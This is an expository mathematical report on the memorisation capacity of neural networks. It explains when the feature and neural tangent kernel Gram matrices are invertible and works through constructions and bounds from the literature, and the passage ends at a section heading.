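# How many hidden units a neural network needs to fit N training points, and when the training Gram matrix is invertible

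## The question and the two matrices behind it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to bring the function's outputs close to known answers, called labels. The training set consists of N inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each a list of d numbers, and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$. A network memorises, interpolates or exactly fits the training set when its output on every $x_i$ equals $y_i$. How big a network must be to do this is an old problem, which *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) traces back to the 1960s. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions made about the inputs, labels and weights, but much of the theory reduces to whether a certain N-by-N matrix is invertible.

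### Units, layers and parameters

The simplest network has one hidden layer. Each of its m units takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed function σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the m results:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

The width m is the number of hidden units. Each unit has d input weights, one bias and one output weight, so the network has $P=m(d+2)$ parameters.

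The three activation functions in this report are the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(t,0)$; the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-t})$; and the threshold unit, which outputs 1 for positive $t$ and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The threshold unit's derivative is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent cannot adjust the weights feeding into it. Theorems about threshold networks therefore establish which fits exist but do not cover ordinary training.

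A deeper network feeds each layer's outputs into the next. In the definition that Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use, $x^{(0)}=x$, and then

$$x^{(\ell)}=\sigma\big(W^{(\ell-1)}x^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell-1)}\big)\ \text{ for }\ell=1,\dots,L,\qquad f(x)=W^{(L)}x^{(L)}+b^{(L)}.$$

Here σ acts on each coordinate separately, the depth L is the number of hidden layers, and the width is the size of the largest hidden layer. Usage varies, and the lecture notes *Memorization* point out that the same network may be called "3-layer" or "2-hidden-layer". Two adjacent hidden layers of m units each have $m^2$ weights between them, so a deep network can hold N parameters with layers only about $\sqrt N$ wide.

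CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, has 50,000 training pictures of $3\cdot 32^2=3{,}072$ numbers each. A network with one hidden layer of width $N=50{,}000$ would have about 154 million parameters, but 17 hidden units would be enough to give it more parameters than there are pictures. Much of the theory of memorisation concerns widths between 17 and 50,000.

### Versions of the question

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, ask how large an architecture must be so that, for every dataset of N points with distinct inputs, some parameter setting gives $f(x_i)=y_i$ for all i. We must fix the size before seeing the data, but we can choose the weights afterward. The inputs have to be distinct because a function can't assign two different labels to the same input.

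A weaker requirement is to fit only particular labels. If a hyperplane separates the two classes, a single threshold unit can classify any number of points. Dirksen and colleagues study this version and give bounds that depend on the geometry of the given classes and not on N. They object that the worst-case question reverses normal practice, where people choose a model to suit the data they have. That seems to describe practice accurately. People still study the worst-case version partly because it is tractable, since allowing any labels means working with a whole vector space, which linear algebra handles well.

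One can also restrict the inputs. They are in general position when no d+1 of them lie on a common hyperplane. Their separation δ is the smallest distance between any two of them. A result for generic data covers all datasets except a set of measure zero, so a small random perturbation of the inputs avoids the exceptions with probability one. The VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity, uses a much weaker requirement, that the network can realise every two-class labelling of at least one set of N points. Yang and Yang note that lower bounds obtained this way are correspondingly weak. If the network must do this for every set of N points, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to N, by a 1997 theorem of Sontag's. Results that use far fewer parameters avoid this bound by assuming that the separation is not too small.

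Whether the labels are real numbers or come from a finite list matters just as much. With fewer than N parameters, the networks discussed here cannot fit every vector of N real labels, because the vectors they can produce have zero volume in N-dimensional space. Fewer than N parameters can be enough when the labels come from a finite list, because a single very precise weight can store many labels in its digits. Classification is easier still if the output only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary, since each point then has to satisfy an inequality instead of an equation.

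All of this concerns whether fitting weights exist. Whether gradient descent finds them is a separate question, called trainability. *Memorization* says that its constructions reveal very little about the size that typical training algorithms need. According to Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, the best-known guarantees typically require widths that are a high power of N and weights that stay close to their starting values. Training is called lazy when the weights move so little that the network behaves like its linear approximation at the start.

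A third quantity is measured capacity, the number of labels that trained networks fit in experiments. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2023), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, cite earlier experiments in which networks with roughly a million parameters fitted random labels on CIFAR-10, and networks with 24 million fitted them on 1.2 million ImageNet images. Both come to about 20 parameters per image, though smaller networks might also have worked.

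### The feature matrix

Freeze the hidden layer, so that only the output weights v can move. Put the hidden layer's outputs on $x_i$ into row i of an N-by-m matrix, the feature matrix H:

$$H_{ij}=\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i+b_j).$$

The network's N outputs are then $Hv$, so fitting the data exactly means solving $Hv=y$, a system of N linear equations in m unknowns. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. The system has a solution for every y exactly when H has rank N. Otherwise some row is a combination of the other rows, and the output on that row's training point is the same combination of the outputs on the other points, whatever v is.

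For the three inputs 1, 3 and 5 and the two ReLU units $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(x-2,0)$, the rows of H are (1,0), (3,1) and (5,3). The third row is three times the second minus four times the first, so $f(5)=3f(3)-4f(1)$ for every choice of output weights, and the network cannot fit the labels 0, 0, 1.

The feature Gram matrix $HH^\top$ is the N-by-N table of dot products between the feature vectors of the training points. A square matrix is invertible if another matrix undoes it, and singular otherwise. $HH^\top$ is invertible exactly when H has rank N, because if $HH^\top u=0$ for some nonzero u, then $\|H^\top u\|^2=u^\top HH^\top u=0$, so the entries of u are the coefficients of a linear relation among the rows of H. When the inverse exists, $v=H^\top(HH^\top)^{-1}y$ fits the labels and has the smallest norm of any v that does.

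### The Jacobian

A single ReLU unit, $\max((x-3)/2,\,0)$, produces the labels 0, 0, 1. The obstacle was the frozen hidden layer. Once the hidden weights can change, the outputs no longer depend linearly on the parameters, and no single matrix determines whether the network can fit the labels.

What remains is a linear approximation. Write θ for the list of all P parameters. The Jacobian J is the N-by-P matrix of derivatives $J_{ip}=\partial f(x_i)/\partial\theta_p$, and a small change Δθ shifts the N outputs by about $J\,\Delta\theta$. To first order, removing the remaining errors means solving $J\,\Delta\theta=y-f$, where f now stands for the vector of current outputs. By the same argument as before, this has a solution for every vector of errors exactly when the N-by-N matrix

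$$K=JJ^\top$$

is invertible. K is the neural tangent kernel matrix, or NTK matrix; "tangent" refers to the linear approximation.

The same matrix also appears in training. A gradient step of size η on the squared error $\tfrac12\|f-y\|^2$ changes the parameters by $-\eta J^\top(f-y)$, and so changes the outputs by about $-\eta K(f-y)$. *Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* (2025) therefore treats K as a complete description of how the outputs change, which is exact in the limit of very small steps.

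H sits inside J, a fact that *PINNing the pion* (2026) uses in its own rank proof: the derivative of $f(x_i)$ with respect to $v_j$ is just $H_{ij}$. So K equals $HH^\top$ plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and if the feature Gram matrix is invertible then K is too. The converse fails. In the three-point example, with both output weights equal to 1,

$$HH^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&5\\3&10&18\\5&18&34\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}3&7&11\\7&30&50\\11&50&86\end{pmatrix}.$$

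The first has determinant 0 and the second has determinant 96.

Invertibility is a yes-or-no property, but proofs usually need a number, such as the smallest eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. The eigenvalues of a Gram matrix are never negative, and the smallest is zero exactly when the matrix is singular. For K above, they range from about 0.48 to 117. If the hidden layer is frozen and the labels $y$ point along the eigenvector for $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue of $HH^\top$, then fitting them requires output weights of size at least $\|y\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. When $\lambda_{\min}$ is $10^{-12}$, the matrix is still invertible, but these weights must be at least a million times larger than the labels.

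### The two rank conditions

An N-by-N matrix is invertible only if its rank is N, and a matrix has rank no greater than its number of columns. Hence:

$$N=\operatorname{rank}(HH^\top)=\operatorname{rank}(H)\le m,\quad\text{so an invertible }HH^\top\text{ requires } m\ge N;$$

$$N=\operatorname{rank}(JJ^\top)=\operatorname{rank}(J)\le P,\quad\text{so an invertible }K\text{ requires } P\ge N.$$

For CIFAR-10 and one hidden layer, this means 50,000 units for the feature matrix and 17 for the Jacobian. Bombari and colleagues conclude that any proof using a feature matrix needs a layer about N units wide, and that proofs for narrower networks need the whole Jacobian.

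An output bias adds a column of ones to H, which is why Petersen and Zech can fit N points with N−1 units. A network with c outputs has c equations per point, so N becomes Nc, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) observe in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If σ were linear, for example, H would have rank at most d+1 however many units the network had.

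A network with $P\ge N$ is overparameterised. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) gives the usual intuition for why an exact fit would need this many parameters, which is that solving N equations generally takes N degrees of freedom. The intuition is sound for arbitrary real labels but not for labels from a finite list, which some deep networks can fit with far fewer than N parameters. K is singular at those weights even though the fit is exact, so an invertible K is one way to achieve memorisation but is not required for it.

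### A different matrix with a similar name

Readers who know regression will have met $H^\top H$, the m-by-m matrix in the equations $H^\top H\,v=H^\top y$ of ordinary least squares. It is a different object. It is invertible when the columns of H are independent, which requires $m\le N$, the opposite condition. In the three-point example it is

$$H^\top H=\begin{pmatrix}35&18\\18&10\end{pmatrix},$$

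with determinant 26. It is invertible, and least squares duly returns a unique best answer, which for the labels 0, 0, 1 is not an exact fit.

A "full rank" result does not always mean that K is invertible. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) proves that a Jacobian has full column rank for almost every choice of $2P+1$ sample points. With more samples than parameters, K is always singular. Transposed notation is a smaller source of confusion. *Fit without fear* (2021) puts the transpose on the first factor of the tangent kernel because it stores the derivatives with one column per training point, but the product is the same K. The safe check is the matrix's size, because the Gram matrices that matter for memorisation have N rows.

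### Why exact fitting matters

Practitioners often train networks to zero training error, although the error is not a convex function of the weights and gradient descent could in principle stall far from a fit. Most explanations of why gradient descent does not stall begin with exact fitting. The gradient of the squared error is $J^\top(f-y)$. Where K is invertible, this gradient is zero only if every error is zero, so training cannot stop there without fitting the data. Liu and colleagues base a theory of convergence on the smallest eigenvalue of K, which is zero at every weight setting when $P<N$. Bombari and colleagues describe the standard proof as first showing that K is well conditioned (its smallest eigenvalue is safely above zero) at the random starting weights, then showing that it has not changed much by the time the error reaches zero. An exact fit does not guarantee accuracy on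 new data. Petersen and Zech point out that an architecture able to fit more than N points can fit the N training points and still take any value at a further one.

### The scales to come

The sizes below ignore constant and logarithmic factors unless a constant is shown. The square root of N is a width in the third row. In the fourth row, it is both the number of hidden layers and the number of parameters.

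| Width | Hidden layers | Parameters | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | Nd | Distinct inputs, any real labels; the hidden layer can stay frozen once its features are independent (Petersen and Zech) |
| 4N/d | 1 | 4N | Inputs in general position, any real labels; ReLU units with hidden weights chosen to suit the data (*Memorization*) |
| √N | 2 or more, a fixed number | N | Random inputs from a well-behaved distribution, with d at least of order √N; smooth activation; any real labels, to within any chosen error (Bombari and colleagues) |
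| Constant | √N | √N | Fixed d; separation no smaller than a fixed power of 1/N; labels from a finite list; ReLU weights that store data in their digits (Yang and Yang) |

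## Why one hidden layer of N units can fit any N points

With only the ReLU units $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(x-2,0)$, the outputs at the inputs 1, 3 and 5 always satisfy $f(5)=3f(3)-4f(1)$. Adding a third unit, $\max(x-4,0)$, removes this restriction. It is zero at 1 and 3 and equals 1 at 5, so its output weight changes $f(5)$ without changing the other two outputs. Adding one unit per training point in this way proves the general theorem that, for any N distinct inputs, there are N hidden units that make the N-by-N feature matrix H invertible. The output weights $v=H^{-1}y$ then fit any labels y.

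### A triangular matrix

We first turn each input into a single number by choosing a direction a in d-dimensional space and setting $t_i=a\cdot x_i$. Two distinct inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ get the same number only if a is perpendicular to $x_i-x_j$, and such directions form a hyperplane. The N(N−1)/2 pairs of inputs give finitely many hyperplanes, which together have zero volume, so almost every a gives N different numbers. We then number the points so that $t_1<\dots<t_N$.

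Now choose N switching points that interleave with the data, $b_1<t_1<b_2<t_2<\dots<b_N<t_N$, and let unit j compute $\max(a\cdot x-b_j,\,0)$. This unit is zero on the first j−1 points and positive on the rest, so

$$H_{ij}=\max(t_i-b_j,\,0)=0\ \text{ whenever } j>i,\qquad \det H=\prod_{i=1}^{N}(t_i-b_i)>0.$$

This matrix is triangular because all entries above the diagonal are zero, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. We can solve the equations $Hv=y$ one at a time, since the first contains only $v_1$, the second only $v_1$ and $v_2$, and so on. Each new unit corrects the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier points.

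For the inputs 0, 1 and 2, take a = 1 and the switching points −1, 0 and 1. (A switching point may coincide with the previous input, because the ReLU is zero there too.) The three features are $\max(x+1,0)$, $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(x-1,0)$, and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\2&1&0\\3&2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det H=1.$$

Suppose the labels are 1, −1 and 2. The first equation gives $v_1=1$. The second is $2+v_2=-1$, so $v_2=-3$. The third is $3-6+v_3=2$, so $v_3=5$. Between 0 and 2, the graph of the resulting function joins the three data points with straight lines.

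All N units share the same input weights, so the construction uses d numbers for a, N switching points and N output weights, or 2N+d in total. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 distinct numbers, about twice the minimum for arbitrary real labels. The number of units exceeds its own minimum by a much larger factor. The construction is also a poor way to learn about pictures, because the output depends only on a single weighted sum of the pixels, and different pictures with the same sum get the same output.

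With an output bias, this construction needs one fewer hidden unit, because the bias's column of ones can replace the first ReLU's column, which only had to be nonzero at the first point. In the example, the features 1, $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(x-1,0)$ give the rows (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,2,1), again with determinant 1, and the function $1-2\max(x,0)+5\max(x-1,0)$ fits the same labels.

### Invertible does not mean well conditioned

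The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so all three eigenvalues of the H above equal 1. That looks ideal, but H is not symmetric, and its eigenvalues do not tell us how hard the fitting problem is. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix do:

$$HH^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\2&5&8\\3&8&14\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{has eigenvalues of about } 0.10,\ 0.52\ \text{and}\ 19.4.$$

The largest eigenvalue is almost 200 times the smallest. Suppose we freeze the hidden layer and find the output weights by gradient descent, although with only three evenly spaced points we could solve for them exactly by hand. With a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue, the error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue shrinks by about half a percent per step, so reducing it a thousandfold takes about 1,300 steps.

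The ratio gets worse with N. For N inputs spaced one unit apart, with each switching point on the previous input, the determinant is 1 whatever N is, and the output weights are the second differences of the labels,

$$v_i=y_i-2y_{i-1}+y_{i-2},$$

where labels before the first count as zero. The smallest eigenvalue of $HH^\top$ never falls below 1/16, but the largest grows in proportion to $N^4$. Spacing matters as well. If neighbouring inputs are δ apart, every output weight is divided by δ, since the weights are now changes of slope. Fitting the labels 1 and −1 to neighbouring points 0.001 apart therefore takes output weights in the thousands.

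### Why almost every choice of weights works for smooth activations

The ReLU construction uses specially chosen hidden weights, but with a suitable smooth activation, almost any hidden weights work. Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, prove this for a layer of at least N−1 units, where the next layer's bias adds a column of ones to the matrix of hidden outputs. They assume that the activation σ is analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. It must also be strictly increasing, and either bounded or, like the softplus $\log(1+e^t)$, decay exponentially on the left and grow at most linearly on the right. The sigmoid and tanh are bounded and meet all these conditions.

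Their proof first finds one choice of weights that works. As before, project the inputs to distinct numbers $t_1<\dots<t_N$. Fix a number β, and let unit j output

$$\sigma\big(\alpha(t_j-t_i)+\beta\big)$$

on point i, where α sets how steep the unit is. On its own point, i = j, the unit outputs σ(β) for every α. As α grows, its output on earlier points tends to the upper limit of σ, and its output on later points tends to the lower limit, μ. For three points, the sigmoid and β = 0, the matrix made of the column of ones and the two units tends to

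$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&1\\1&0&\tfrac12\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting each row from the one below it does not change the determinant and leaves a triangular matrix with 1, −½ and −½ on the diagonal, so the limit matrix has determinant ¼. For N points and a general bounded σ, the determinant is $(\mu-\sigma(\beta))^{N-1}$, which is nonzero because σ is strictly increasing and so never reaches its lower limit μ. Since the determinant varies continuously with α, it is also nonzero at some finite steepness.

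Softplus is unbounded, so the matrix does not converge as α grows. Nguyen and Hein instead write the determinant as a sum over all N! permutations and choose β so that σ(β) is not zero. Every permutation except the identity contributes a product with at least one factor that shrinks exponentially in α, while the other factors grow at most linearly. These products therefore go to zero, leaving $\sigma(\beta)^{N-1}$.

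The second half of the proof extends this one example to almost all weights. The determinant is a polynomial in the matrix entries, and the entries are analytic functions of the weights, so the determinant is also an analytic function of the weights. If an analytic function of one variable is zero on an interval, all its derivatives are zero there, so its power series is zero and the function is zero everywhere. Similarly, an analytic function of several variables is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The determinant is nonzero for the steep units, so it is not zero everywhere. Therefore, if we draw the hidden weights at random from any distribution with a density, the matrix has rank N with probability one. This also holds with more than N units, because adding columns cannot lower the rank.

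This argument is short and general, but it gives no estimate of the smallest eigenvalue. A determinant can be nonzero for almost all weights and still be extremely small for most of them. Proofs that require such an estimate usually derive it from the randomness of the weights.

### A wide layer further up

The wide layer can also come later in the network. The argument assumes only that the inputs are distinct, so it applies to a later layer if the earlier layers map the N points to distinct feature vectors. Nguyen and Hein show that they almost always do. A strictly increasing activation maps different numbers to different numbers, so a first-layer unit with weights w gives the same output for $x_i$ and $x_j$ only when $w\cdot(x_i-x_j)=0$. As before, the weights that satisfy this for some pair of points lie on finitely many hyperplanes. For almost every w, the first layer therefore maps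 the N inputs to distinct feature vectors, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer up to the wide one.

The earlier layers can be very narrow. One unit per layer is enough to keep N points distinct, since it only has to map them to N different numbers. With a sigmoid, a layer of N−1 units can then turn those numbers into a feature matrix of rank N, counting the column of ones. Without the nonlinearity, each layer can raise the rank by at most one, through the bias, so a narrow layer near the input limits the rank of every layer above it.

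If the wide layer is the last hidden layer, the output weights can fit the labels directly. If narrower sigmoid layers follow, a fit still exists. The wide layer can feed any N numbers into a unit of the next layer, so we can shift and rescale the labels into the range of the sigmoid, work backward to the numbers that produce them, and choose the wide layer's outgoing weights to give those numbers. Nguyen and Hein proved the rank result as a step toward a theorem about local minima, which needs further assumptions on the layers above.

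### From threshold units to any activation that is not a polynomial

Before ReLUs became popular, Huang and Huang (1991) built a triangular matrix from threshold units in *Bounds on the Number of Hidden Neurons in Multilayer Perceptrons*. In any finite set, the point farthest from the origin lies alone on one side of some hyperplane. They use that hyperplane for the first hidden unit, remove the point, and repeat with the remaining points until only one is left, after N−1 rounds. Unit j outputs 1 on point j and 0 on every later point, and the constant in the output layer supplies the last column, so the matrix is triangular with ones on its diagonal. The matrix depends only on the inputs, so the same hidden layer also works for a network with several outputs, each with its own output weights.

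Later the same year, Sartori and Antsaklis (1991), in *A Simple Method to Derive Bounds on the Size*, pointed out that it is enough for H, with its column of ones, to have rank N, so the geometry isn't needed. Their example uses a network with 27 tanh units to divide seven letters into two classes. Each letter appears in four positions on a 4-by-4 grid, which gives 28 patterns.

They also argued that the hidden weights can be chosen almost arbitrarily, because the weights that make H singular lie on a hyperplane in weight space. This conclusion is correct for tanh units, although those weights generally form a curved set, but it is wrong for threshold units, which their paper also covers. A threshold unit's outputs on the training points change only when its hyperplane in input space crosses one of those points. Any singular H therefore stays singular throughout a small region of weight space,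 and random weights land in such regions with positive probability. Their main theorem is unaffected because it assumes the rank condition.

The next results allowed a wider class of activations. According to Petersen and Zech, Ito proved the result for continuous, nondecreasing activations that run from 0 to 1, and later work dropped the requirement that they be nondecreasing. Huang and Babri (1998), in *Upper bounds on the number of hidden neurons in feedforward networks*, assumed only a bounded nonlinear activation with a limit at +∞ or −∞. The triangular argument shows why these conditions are enough. If σ(t) tends to L as t grows, and σ(β) is different from L, we can point the steep units the other way, so that unit j tends to L on every later point. We then subtract L times the column of ones from each unit's column. The entries below the diagonal now tend to zero, and the diagonal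 entries are σ(β) − L. The entries above the diagonal need not converge, since the activation may oscillate forever on the other side, but they are bounded, so the determinant still tends to the product of the diagonal entries, which is nonzero.

Pinkus's interpolation theorem of 1999 reduced the condition to a single word: the activation must not be a polynomial. More precisely, N units can fit any N distinct points if σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Petersen and Zech give a version that also allows some discontinuous activations, including the threshold unit, and their proof is the most revealing of all. Consider the columns that a single unit can contribute to H,

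$$\big(\sigma(w\cdot x_1+b),\ \dots,\ \sigma(w\cdot x_N+b)\big),$$

for every possible w and b. These are vectors in N-dimensional space. If together they span the space, then some N of them already do, and those N units give an invertible H. If they do not span it, then a network of any width whatever can only produce outputs in some smaller subspace, and there are labels that it cannot even come close to. That would contradict the universal approximation theorem, which states that wide enough networks with such an activation approximate every continuous function as closely as desired. A theorem about unlimited width thus yields an exact count, and N appears in it as the dimension of the space of labels.

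This step needs the linear output layer, because approximation alone does not imply exact fitting. Petersen and Zech's counterexample is the set of continuous functions on [0,1] whose value at 0 is rational. These functions approximate every continuous function, but none of them equals $\sqrt2$ at 0.

A more elementary proof, by Constantinescu and Popescu (2024), in *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks*, also pins down which polynomials cause trouble. Project the inputs to distinct numbers $t_i$ as before and suppose that the columns do not span the space. Then there are coefficients $c_i$, not all zero, with

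$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\sigma(a t_i-b)=0\quad\text{for every } a \text{ and } b.$$

Smooth σ first if necessary, by averaging it over a small window. Then differentiate k times with respect to a and set a = 0, which leaves

$$\sigma^{(k)}(-b)\,\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,t_i^{\,k}=0.$$

If the k-th derivative of σ is nonzero somewhere, we can choose b so that the first factor is not zero, and the sum must vanish. Doing this for k = 0, 1, …, N−1 gives N equations whose matrix is the Vandermonde matrix of powers of the $t_i$, which is invertible when the $t_i$ are distinct. All the $c_i$ are then zero, which is a contradiction. The argument fails only if one of those derivatives is zero everywhere, that is, if σ is a polynomial of degree at most N−2. It still works for a polynomial of degree N−1, which agrees with the fact that such a polynomial can pass through any N points with distinct x-coordinates.

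### Drawing the hidden weights at random

If almost any hidden weights work, they don't need to be trained. Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006) used this observation in *Extreme learning machine* to build a training method. It draws the hidden weights and biases at random, computes H, and solves for the output weights by least squares, choosing the solution of smallest norm if there are several. With N units the fit is exact. They expect most applications to need far fewer than N units, in which case the method finds the output weights that minimize the squared error for the random features it drew. They report training up to thousands of times faster than with the gradient-based methods of the day.

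Solving the equations for an exact fit by elimination takes a number of arithmetic operations that grows as the cube of N. For CIFAR-10, it would take around $10^{14}$ operations, which is feasible on current hardware, and H would have 2.5 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

Huang and colleagues' theorem that H is invertible with probability one for every infinitely differentiable activation is too strong. A counterexample is σ(t) = t, for which H has rank at most d+1 and so is not invertible when N > d+1. Their proof differentiates a linear relation many times and concludes that no solution exists because there are more equations than unknowns, but the extra equations may be redundant or reduce to 0 = 0. Excluding polynomials is not enough to fix the theorem. The function that equals $e^{-1/t}$ for positive t and zero otherwise is infinitely differentiable and not a polynomial,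 yet a random unit with this activation can be zero on the whole training set, which makes H singular. The result does hold if the activation is analytic and not a polynomial. Pinkus's theorem then gives one choice of weights for which H is invertible, and Nguyen and Hein's measure-zero argument extends this to almost all weights. The sigmoid units in Huang and colleagues' experiments meet this condition.

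### Where the result fails

If σ is a polynomial of degree p, every unit computes a polynomial of degree at most p in the d input coordinates, and so does every sum of units. Such polynomials form a space of dimension $\binom{d+p}{p}$, so

$$\operatorname{rank}H\le\binom{d+p}{p}$$

however many units there are. (Constantinescu and Popescu's published formula is one smaller, because it leaves out the constant term. A straight line does fit two points on a graph, which their count would forbid.) How much this matters depends heavily on the input dimension. With a quadratic activation and 10 inputs the cap is 66 training points. With the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10 it is 4,723,201, far more than the 50,000 pictures.

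Staying below the cap does not guarantee a fit. Quadratic polynomials in two variables form a space of dimension six, but if six points all lie on the unit circle, the polynomial $x^2+y^2-1$ is zero on all of them and the rank is at most five. Micchelli's theorem rules out such failures for units that respond to the distance from a centre, with one centre on each data point. For suitable functions of the distance, the resulting matrix is invertible for every set of distinct points in every dimension, without any random choice of parameters. Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2026), in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, recall that this guarantee caused much excitement among specialists. One example is the matrix with entries $\sqrt{1+\|x_i-x_k\|^2}$.

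Adding layers overcomes the polynomial cap because stacking L layers of degree p produces polynomials of degree $p^L$. Constantinescu and Popescu use this to show that deep networks can fit any dataset with any activation that is not a straight line. By their argument, 16 layers of quadratic units are enough for 50,000 points.

The cap does not apply to ReLU networks, but random weights can still make H singular. A ReLU unit is dead, meaning it outputs zero on the whole training set, if its weighted sum is negative or zero at every point. A dead unit contributes a column of zeros to H, and when m = N, one such column makes H singular. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2, with each unit's weight and bias drawn from a standard normal distribution, a unit is dead with probability about 0.32, and at least one of three units is dead with probability about 0.69. Three units that are active on every point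 also make H singular, because they all compute straight lines there, and three straight lines on three points are linearly dependent. So for ReLU networks the theorem guarantees that suitable hidden weights exist, but not that N random units will have them. Drawing more units helps. Constantinescu and Popescu show that on the order of N log N random units suffice for a broad class of continuous activations, improving on an earlier result that needed N log² N.

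Without biases, some networks cannot fit every set of N points, however wide they are. A ReLU network of any depth without biases satisfies $f(2x)=2f(x)$, because $\max(2t,0)=2\max(t,0)$ at every unit, so it cannot give x and 2x the same nonzero label. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2020) gives a similar example with the activation $z^p$ and two inputs on a line.

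They also prove that, without biases, almost all weights give full rank if the inputs all differ in some coordinate and the activation is analytic with nonzero derivatives at zero up to order N. They mistakenly list the sigmoid as an example. Its second derivative at zero is zero, and the theorem fails for it. Because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, a sigmoid network without biases satisfies f(1) + f(−1) = 2f(0), so no number of units can fit the labels 0, 1, 0 at the inputs −1, 0, 1. Hidden biases remove the problem because they can shift each unit to a point where none of the activation's derivatives is zero. Mhaskar and colleagues cite the fact that every infinitely differentiable function other than a polynomial has such a point.

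Two identical inputs produce identical rows in H, so the Gram matrix is singular at any width. If the inputs have the same label, deleting one copy fixes this and leaves an equivalent problem.

### When N units are necessary

Every construction so far chooses the hidden weights from the inputs alone, or at random, and uses the labels only to compute the output weights. Under that restriction, the minimum number of hidden units is N, because H can have rank N only if m is at least N. Sartori and Antsaklis include an output bias, which lowers the minimum to N−1.

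Restricting the labels to 1 and −1 does not lower this number. With m frozen units and no output bias, the outputs Hv lie in a space of dimension at most m. Some m of the N outputs therefore determine all the others, so the space contains at most $2^m$ of the $2^N$ possible label vectors. With N−1 units, at least half of the labellings have no exact fit. Requiring only the correct sign does not lower the number either. The two frozen ReLU units at the start of this section satisfy $f(5)-3f(3)+4f(1)=0$, so they cannot make f positive at 1 and 5 and negative at 3. Any linear relation among the rows of H rules out some pattern of signs in the same way.

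The minimum can drop when the hidden weights may depend on the labels, as it did when a single ReLU unit fitted the labels 0, 0, 1. How far it drops depends on the inputs and the activation. Huang and Huang give an example where it does not drop, in which N points lie on a line, neighbouring points have different labels, and the hidden units are threshold units. The output can change between two neighbours only if some unit's hyperplane passes between them, and a hyperplane that does not contain the line crosses it at most once. There are N−1 gaps, so the network needs N−1 units even if training can adjust every weight. Points in general position in d dimensions need fewer units, because a single hyperplane can pass through any d of them.

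## Fitting N points with fewer units by training every layer

A hyperplane in d dimensions can pass through any d points, so a hidden unit whose weights we choose after seeing the labels can fit about d training points. This reduces the number of units from N to about N/d. Each unit has about d weights, so the network still has about N parameters, and it cannot fit arbitrary real labels with fewer. The number of units needed to hold N parameters depends on the input dimension and the number of hidden layers.

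### Why arbitrary real labels need N parameters

For fixed inputs, a network with P parameters maps a P-dimensional space of weights to an N-dimensional space of outputs. If P is less than N and the activation is continuously differentiable, the set of outputs the network can produce has zero volume. If the labels are drawn from a distribution with a density, then with probability one no choice of weights fits them. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, derive this from Sard's theorem. Under this theorem, the set of outputs at weights where the Jacobian has rank below N has zero volume. When P is less than N, the Jacobian has fewer than N columns, so its rank is below N at all weights and the set includes every output the network can produce.

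A direct argument also works when P is less than N. A bounded region of weight space can be cut into about $\varepsilon^{-P}$ cubes of side ε. Within one cube, the outputs vary by at most a constant times ε, so they fit into a ball whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{N}$. The total volume of the balls is proportional to $\varepsilon^{N-P}$, which goes to zero with ε, so the outputs from the region have zero volume. Countably many such regions cover weight space, so the set of all possible outputs also has zero volume.

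The volume argument requires only a bounded rate of change. Continuity alone is not enough, because Peano's curve maps a line segment continuously onto a whole square. Madden and Thrampoulidis exclude such maps by assuming a continuous derivative, but this also excludes the ReLU. ReLU networks do have a bounded rate of change on every bounded region of weight space, so the bound covers them too, in agreement with a 2022 result that Yang and Yang cite.

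The bound applies only to exact fits, since a set of zero volume can still come close to every point. Sontag (1990), in *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, gives the example of a single sine unit with one adjustable weight w. Suppose the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are real numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals. As w varies, the vector $(\sin wx_1,\dots,\sin wx_N)$ traces out only a curve, but this curve comes arbitrarily close to every vector with entries between −1 and 1, so one parameter can produce every two-class labelling of these inputs. It cannot do so for every set of inputs. For common activations, Sontag's 1997 theorem shows that a network needs at least (N−1)/2 parameters to produce every two-class labelling of every set of N inputs, even if only sets in general position are considered.

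### One hidden unit for every d points

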